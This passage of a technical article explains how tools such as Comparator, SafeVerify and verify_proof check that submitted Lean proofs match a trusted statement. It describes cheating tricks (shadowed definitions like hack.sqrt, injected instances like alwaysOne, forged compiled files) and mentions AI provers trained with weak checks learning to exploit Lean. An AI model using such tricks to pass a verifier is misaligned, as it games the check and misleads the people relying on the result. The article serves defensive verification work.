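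For the file with `hack.sqrt`, step 3 compares these two expressions (some hidden arguments are left out):

```
trusted copy:  @Eq ℝ (Real.sqrt 4) 4
submission:    @Eq ℝ (hack.sqrt 4) 4
```

The constants differ, so the program rejects the file. The fake power operation fails at the same step because the submission has `alwaysOne` where the trusted copy has `instPowNat`. A hypothesis hidden in a `variable` line also fails there, because it adds the premise `2 = 3` to the front of the expression.

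The altered `year` passes step 3 because both statements mention a constant called `year`. It fails at step 4, where the program finds 2025 in one definition and 15 in the other. If the submitter changed `gap` instead, the two definitions of `year` would match, and the program would find the difference one level down, in the definitions of `gap`.

Step 4 also catches a submitter who leaves out Mathlib and defines a function whose full name really is `Real.sqrt`.

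No step depends on Lean's printed output, so a file that makes Lean print `Demo.False` as `False` gains nothing by it.

### Why matching the source text is not enough

Some benchmarks compare text, which is easier than comparing kernel expressions. In *FATE* (2025), a series of algebra benchmarks, the evaluators standardise the imports and check that every definition, instance and lemma statement from the problem appears in the submission, unchanged and in the right order. The theorem's text must also match exactly. Lean then compiles the file.

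These comparisons catch an altered `year` but would accept a file containing `alwaysOne`, because the submitter can add that instance above the theorem without changing any of the original text. Banning added declarations would stop this, but long proofs need helper definitions and lemmas, and *FATE* deliberately allows them. Unlike LongCat's syntax-tree check, a comparison of kernel expressions can show whether an added instance affects the statement, because the expression includes any instance the statement uses.

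### Comparator

Comparator is the official Lean tool for this check. According to Comparator's documentation, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, wrote the tool for a series of AI mathematics competitions. It was originally a separate program that users had to install along with several others, but it is now a command, `lake comparator`, in Lean's build tool, Lake.

The checking party writes a challenge file:

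```lean
-- Challenge.lean
theorem fermat : ∀ a b c n : Nat,
    0 < a → 0 < b → 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := sorry
```

The submitter provides a solution file with a theorem of the same name and a proof, which may rely on other files. A short configuration file, also written by the checking party, names the two modules, the theorems to check and the permitted axioms:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
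  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["fermat"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"]
}
```

Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox built with the Linux program bubblewrap. According to *Lake* in The Lean Language Reference, code in the sandbox can read the system's tools but can't access home directories, and it can write only to the project's build directory. It has network access while Lake fetches the project's dependencies, but not during compilation.

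Henrik Böving, Comparator's developer, told Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, that Lean's compiled files consist largely of pointers into memory, which Lean follows without checking them, so a forged file could take over the program that loads it. Comparator therefore has a separate process, also in the sandbox, load the compiled solution and export its contents in a plain format. The checking program reads only the export. Böving said at the time that the checking logic, without the safeguards around it, was 176 lines long.

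Joseph Myers asked Böving about a submission that changes Lean's prelude, the basic definitions that every file normally imports. For example, the kernel uses fast built-in arithmetic for `Nat.add`, so its result could be wrong if the submission gave that name to a different function. Böving replied that Comparator would notice a changed definition if the challenge used it, but might miss one that only the solution used. According to the current documentation, Comparator now always compares the basic definitions that have a special meaning to the kernel, whether or not the statement mentions them.

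#### Several kernels

A matching statement does not help if the kernel accepts a wrong proof of it. The option `--paranoid` therefore requires five checkers besides Lean's own kernel to accept the solution. Two of them, lean4lean and nanoda, come from independent developers. Another, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that set theory provides a model for anything it accepts. The Lean Language Reference recommends the option whenever a submission might be malicious.

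Recent kernel bugs support this advice. Lean 4.33.0, released in August 2026, fixed several, and its release notes in The Lean Language Reference mark two of them as soundness bugs that affected Comparator users. An external checker such as nanoda would have protected those users.

#### What the operator still has to get right

Comparator's guarantee depends on the challenge file and everything it imports being correct. The operator must also trust the Lake configuration and the listed dependencies, start without an existing build directory, and run the command from an unprivileged account. The sandbox works only on Linux. The operator can switch it off on other systems, but according to the manual, the result is then not trustworthy.

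The documentation of the older, separate version also assumed that nobody had compiled the solution on the same machine before, because its code could have edited the challenge file. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev objected that this didn't fit real work, because someone who spends weeks on a proof compiles parts of it all the time. Rute and Chris Henson pointed out that people can compile as often as they like if the final check runs on a fresh copy of the project and the challenge file is kept somewhere safe.

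Comparator can also check exports made elsewhere, which helps when a proof is too large to export on the reviewer's machine. The solution's export can come from a computer the reviewer doesn't control, because Comparator treats the solution as untrusted, but the challenge's export must come from a trusted source. The reviewer still needs enough computing power to run the kernels on the exported proof.

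A related command, `lake check`, needs no challenge file. It rebuilds a project in the same sandbox, replays it and checks that the project uses only the standard axioms. Because it has no trusted copy of the statement to compare against, it would accept `Demo.False` and `hack.sqrt`.

### SafeVerify and verify_proof

SafeVerify is an older tool by a developer who uses the name GasStationManager. It takes two compiled files, a target and a submission, and replays both through the kernel. It then requires every declaration in the target to have a counterpart in the submission with the same name, kind and type. The bodies of definitions must match too, unless they depend on `sorry`. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions.

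According to its documentation, SafeVerify replays the submitted file but not its imports, and it leaves compilation to the operator, who should do it in a sandbox. SafeVerify rejects a submitted file that alters `year`, but it could miss an edit to Mathlib if the operator compiled the submission against the edited copy. The operator therefore has to supply a clean library.

AXLE's `verify_proof` also compares a submission's types and definitions with a separate formal statement, and rejects missing proofs and non-standard axioms. By default, it replaces the submission's imports with its own, so a submitter can't choose a different library.

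The three tools apply different standards for when two statements match. Comparator requires them to be the same expression. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* explains that the `verify_proof` tool by default also accepts statements that become the same after the kernel unfolds definitions and computes. This is logically safe, since a proof of one such statement is also a proof of the other. The tool still rejects a statement that uses `hack.sqrt` in place of Mathlib's `Real.sqrt`, because `hack.sqrt 4` unfolds to 4 and `Real.sqrt 4` does not.

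To save time, `verify_proof` does not replay the proof. It assumes that the kernel has checked every declaration in Lean's environment, but a program written to deceive it could add declarations without that check. Axiom Math says it doesn't expect to change this and recommends also running a stricter tool on untrusted code.

#### Speed and agreement

Xin and colleagues also timed the three tools in their comparison on 1,000 AXLE requests, allowing up to ten minutes per request. For this test they set `verify_proof` to compare types without unfolding anything, as the other two do.

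| | `verify_proof` | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per request | 0.97 s | 10.1 s | 95.7 s |
| Total time for all requests | 2.6 hours | 10.3 hours | 42 hours |
| Requests with a verdict | 1,000 | 999 | 938 |
| Same verdict as `verify_proof` | n/a | 992 of 999 | 938 of 938 |

Comparator and `verify_proof` agreed on every request that both could finish, though most of those were rejections. The seven disagreements with SafeVerify all involved private declarations, and the theorems themselves matched. Lean stores a private declaration under a name that includes the module, so if the target and the submission contain the same private helper, the two copies have different names and SafeVerify reports the target's copy as missing.

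Comparator was faster on Böving's machine, where it had checked a proof of an Erdős problem in 20 seconds on one core. Kevin Buzzard, who had feared it would take an hour, found this acceptable for a one-time check. It is far too slow for training, where a model produces thousands of proofs per step. Jannis Limperg told Rute that expensive processors sit idle until the checker has finished with those proofs. Limperg asked for a mode that would trust a compiled copy of Mathlib and keep it loaded.

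Böving saw how to build a fast mode but didn't want one in the official tool, because "it passed the checker" should have only one meaning. Niels Voss asked that any faster version at least get a different name. Rute agreed that the slow check should settle anything important, but argued that developers without a good fast check would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean. That is more or less what happened to the LongCat team a few months later. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend putting the strictest available verification into the reward.

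The choice of tool matters less for detecting substituted names than it might seem from these times. Comparing the statements and definitions is quick. According to Böving, Comparator spends most of its time compiling, exporting and reading the files. It also rechecks library proofs that `verify_proof` accepts without checking. A training system can therefore check for `alwaysOne` on every attempt, even if a full replay each time would be too slow.

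### How lean-eval connects a submission to the statement

Comparator looks up the theorem under the same full name in both files. Solvers may prefer to work in a namespace of their own, where their helper lemmas can't clash with anything in the problem file. The public benchmark lean-eval, which collects problems that are hard to formalise but usually have a known informal proof, handles this with a third file. In outline, its arrangement looks like this:

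```lean
-- Challenge.lean, fixed by the benchmark
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := sorry

-- Submission.lean, written by the solver
namespace Submission
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
end Submission

-- Solution.lean, fixed by the benchmark
import Submission
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := Submission.two_plus_two
```

`Solution.lean` restates the theorem at the top level and uses the solver's theorem as the proof. According to LeanEval's *Submit*, the service copies only the solver's `Submission` files into a clean workspace, so it ignores any edits to `Solution.lean` or `Challenge.lean`. It then runs Comparator, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda must accept the proof.

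`Solution.lean` is a bridge file provided for convenience, but it usually fails to compile if the solver shadows a name inside the namespace, because the theorem no longer fits the restated version. An instance is more dangerous because `Solution.lean` imports the solver's code before it restates the theorem, which is the import order Commelin warned against. Suppose the problem is Fermat's Last Theorem and `Submission.lean` declares `alwaysOne` as a global instance. Lean then uses `alwaysOne` for the restated theorem too, and `Solution.lean` compiles. The submission fails only when Comparator compares the result with `Challenge.lean`, which Lean compiled without the instance.

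The benchmark runs on two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. LeanEval's *Lean Eval* states that the automatic tests check that every problem compiles on both versions but do not compare what the statements mean. If a library definition changed between the versions, the same name would therefore refer to two slightly different problems, another instance of Chow's definition drift.

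### Honest proofs that fail the comparison

A strict comparison rejects some correct proofs. Eric Wieser gave the best-known example to Aniva (2025), in *Track checking function in Pantograph*, who had written another tool of this kind. The trusted copy contains this theorem:

```lean
theorem foo : { (x, y) | x * y < 0 } = ∅ := sorry
```

(The numbers are natural numbers, so no such pair exists.) The submission states the theorem in exactly the same words but defines something else first:

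```lean
def bar := { (x, y) | x * y < 0 }
```

The theorem's kernel expression changes even though the theorem doesn't mention `bar`. To split a pair into `x` and `y`, Lean creates an auxiliary definition and names it after the declaration being compiled. In the trusted copy, this is `foo._match_1`. In the submission, Lean has already created the same auxiliary definition for `bar`, so it reuses `bar._match_1` in the theorem. Step 3 finds two different constants and rejects a legitimate proof.

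Aniva's tool, SafeVerify and Comparator all reject this submission. Wieser considered the two statements equal once Lean unfolds enough definitions, whereas Böving thought they were at best provably equal. Böving advised against making a checker ignore such differences, because tricks of that kind would probably cause trouble eventually and because one of Lean's own functions for unfolding these definitions relies on unverified information. Aniva later got the example accepted by unfolding every definition that appeared in only one of the files, which suggests Wieser was right in this case.

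Böving's workaround is to put the statement in a separate file as a definition and leave that file unchanged. The definition `Goal` in the section on import order is an example. Lean elaborates the statement once, and the trusted copy and the proof both refer to the stored result.

Header lines can cause the same trouble. Thomas Zhu reported that the team behind the AI prover Seed-Prover checked whether each final theorem was equal to the original after unfolding, and got a few false alarms. One cause was the line `open Classical`, which the team sometimes added above a theorem. This line makes more instances available, and Lean may use one of them to decide whether a condition holds. The new instance gives the same answers as the old one, but the kernel can't confirm that by computation. The team inspected these cases by hand.

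Patel's results in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (2025) indicate how often honest proofs fail this check. Three AI coding agents attempted problems from six benchmarks, and SafeVerify accepted 332 of the 371 solutions that compiled without `sorry`. Most of the 39 rejections were due to the compiler-based tactic `native_decide`, and a few to added axioms. Some uses of the tactic were harmless, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. Others replaced the whole proof of a competition problem with a brute-force search. Patel does not mention any rejection over a difference like Wieser's, so such differences seem to be a small problem in practice.

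A false rejection also does less harm than a false acceptance, because the submitter sees the error and can usually fix it by moving a definition or removing an `open` line. The exception is training, where nobody reads the error and the model learns to avoid a valid style of proof.

### Definitions that the submitter has to supply

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the trusted copy has to leave a definition blank:

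```lean
def verdict : Prop := sorry    -- should become True or False
theorem settled : RiemannHypothesis ↔ verdict := sorry
```

Comparator's configuration file can list `verdict` as a blank for the submitter to fill in. Comparator then checks the definition's name and type, and that it uses no forbidden axioms, but does not compare its body. A submitter can therefore define `verdict` as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove only that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator's documentation describes this problem and requires a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

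A reviewer can still misread a shadowed or redefined name in the answer, because the comparison with the trusted statement exempts whatever the submitter writes in the blank. For example, an answer that reads `sqrt 4` could use `hack.sqrt` and equal 4 instead of 2. The reviewer should print the answer with full names and hidden arguments before judging it.

SafeVerify has a wider gap here. It lets the submitter change any definition that depends on `sorry`, including one that is complete but refers to a blank:

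```lean
def base : Nat := sorry
def year : Nat := base + 15
```

The submitter is supposed to fill in only `base` in this problem, but SafeVerify also accepts a new body for `year`. SafeVerify's documentation suggests making `year` a function that takes `base` as an argument, so that `year` no longer depends on `sorry`. Comparator avoids this issue because the checking party lists each blank by name.

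Myers described to Böving two ways the checking party could avoid the blank. If the answer has one standard form, such as a numeral, the trusted copy can state it in that form. If many forms would be acceptable, a person can first approve the submitter's answer and write it into a copy of the challenge file. The tool then checks the proof against a complete statement.

Another solution is to require proofs of theorems about the submitted definition. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a lean-eval task that asks for a quantifier-elimination procedure for real closed fields, number systems that behave like the real numbers. The procedure turns a formula with "for all" and "there exists" into an equivalent one without them. The submitter writes the procedure and proves three theorems about it, so an empty or trivial definition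 fails. This works well for programs, where any procedure with the right properties is acceptable, but it doesn't work for "find a simple formula", since nobody has a formal definition of "simple".

### Theorems with no trusted copy

The method assumes that someone wrote the statement before the proof arrived, which is realistic for a famous conjecture. Rute wants the Lean community to prepare challenge files for many open problems, ideally using only Mathlib. This takes a lot of work. Myers noted that Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, contains over 4,000 lines of supporting material that Mathlib lacks. In the same discussion, Chow thought a new lemma in a preprint was a much harder case, because an average referee can't easily confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, even if the author cooperates.

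In October 2025 Rute and Böving disagreed about how to handle proofs of new results. Rute worried about long AI-generated proofs, especially from models trained by reinforcement learning, and didn't want anyone to have to read thousands of lines. Rute proposed a tool that takes a theorem's name and extracts a small challenge file from the submission, containing only the statement and the definitions it needs. A person would review the small file, and Comparator would check the full submission against it.

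Böving called this "an easy trap for correctness". Comparator's guarantee depends on a challenge file that the operator can trust, and the operator has no reason to trust one generated from an untrusted submission. Rute replied that trusted challenge files often contain mistakes too, and that many proofs never had one, so extracting a challenge afterwards may be the best anyone can do.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a program extracts a challenge from the file with `alwaysOne`. If it copies only the theorem's text, Lean compiles the challenge with the standard power, and Comparator rejects the submission. If it also copies the instance, Comparator accepts the submission, but the reviewer has a file of perhaps ten lines containing `alwaysOne`. Either way, the trick is much easier to catch than in the original file. Böving's warning applies if the reviewer skips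 the small file because a tool produced it, since Comparator then confirms only that the submission matches itself.

Extraction also does not reduce the reading when the definitions are long. For the classification of finite simple groups, the small file would still contain about 5,600 lines.

Rute's other suggestion is safer. A reviewer restates the theorem without copying from the submission, then proves the new version from the submitted theorem. If the submission uses `alwaysOne`, that proof fails because the submitted theorem is not about real powers. If the statement depends on elaborate definitions, the reviewer would also have to write those again and prove that they agree with the submitter's, which can take a lot of work.

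In December 2025 Rute still recommended that authors extract a challenge file after writing the proof, as an ordinary precaution. The file gives readers a short version of the statement to inspect and a serious check that the long proof proves it. *ProofVMM* (2026) credits Buzzard with a list of criteria for important machine-checked proofs. The first is that the statement matches a trusted canonical one. A new theorem can meet that criterion only after someone other than the prover has read the statement and vouched for it.

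### Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath Zero

Users of Rocq can build much of this check from the module system. A module type lists the names that a module must provide, with their types and, where needed, their definitions:

```coq
(* Spec.v, written by the checking party *)
Module Type SPEC.
  Parameter oops : False.
End SPEC.

(* Check.v *)
Require Spec Submission.
Module Checked : Spec.SPEC := Submission.Answer.    (* error *)
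```

Suppose the submitted module `Answer` defines its own `False` as `True` and proves `oops`. Rocq rejects the last line because `Spec.v` refers to the library's `False`, so the submission proves a different proposition. If the module type also contains a definition such as `year := 2025`, the submission's definition must compute to the same value. `Print Assumptions` then lists the axioms the proof depends on, and Rocq's separate checker rechecks the compiled files. The operator has to provide the isolation.

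In Isabelle, whoever checks the proof can write a theory that defines a constant `goal` as the intended statement. A second theory then imports both that theory and the submission, and proves `goal` from the submitted theorem. The command `thm_oracles` shows steps that bypassed the kernel, such as a proof skipped with `sorry`, but it doesn't list axioms, so those have to be checked separately. A submitted theory can also run its own code while Isabelle processes it, so it needs a sandbox, as a Lean file does.

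Metamath Zero, a proof system by Mario Carneiro, has the separation built in. Snir Broshi remarked in the October discussion that Comparator sounded exactly like it. The verifier takes two files. The specification, which people are supposed to read, contains the axioms, definitions, notation and theorem statements, without proofs. The other file contains the proofs and any extra lemmas and definitions they need. The verifier accepts the pair only if the second file proves every theorem in the first.

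A Lean file mixes statements and proofs, and Comparator has to separate them afterwards. In Metamath Zero, the proof file can't change what the specification means, because it can't declare notation for the specification and there is no instance search for an extra declaration to influence. The verifier itself parses the specification using simple fixed rules, whereas Comparator depends on all of Lean's elaboration to compile the challenge file.

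The language is plainer, though, so an author can't rely on type classes to work out which addition `+` stands for, and advanced mathematics takes longer to state. Here too, the specification may leave a blank by declaring a definition without a body and leaving the proof file to supply one. The theorems in the specification then have to determine what the definition means.

Elliot Glazer hoped that Carneiro's tools would one day translate Lean proofs into Metamath, an older system with a very simple logic, so that a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis could become a list of elementary steps. The translated statement would be far from anything a mathematician would write, and someone would still have to compare it with a trusted copy.
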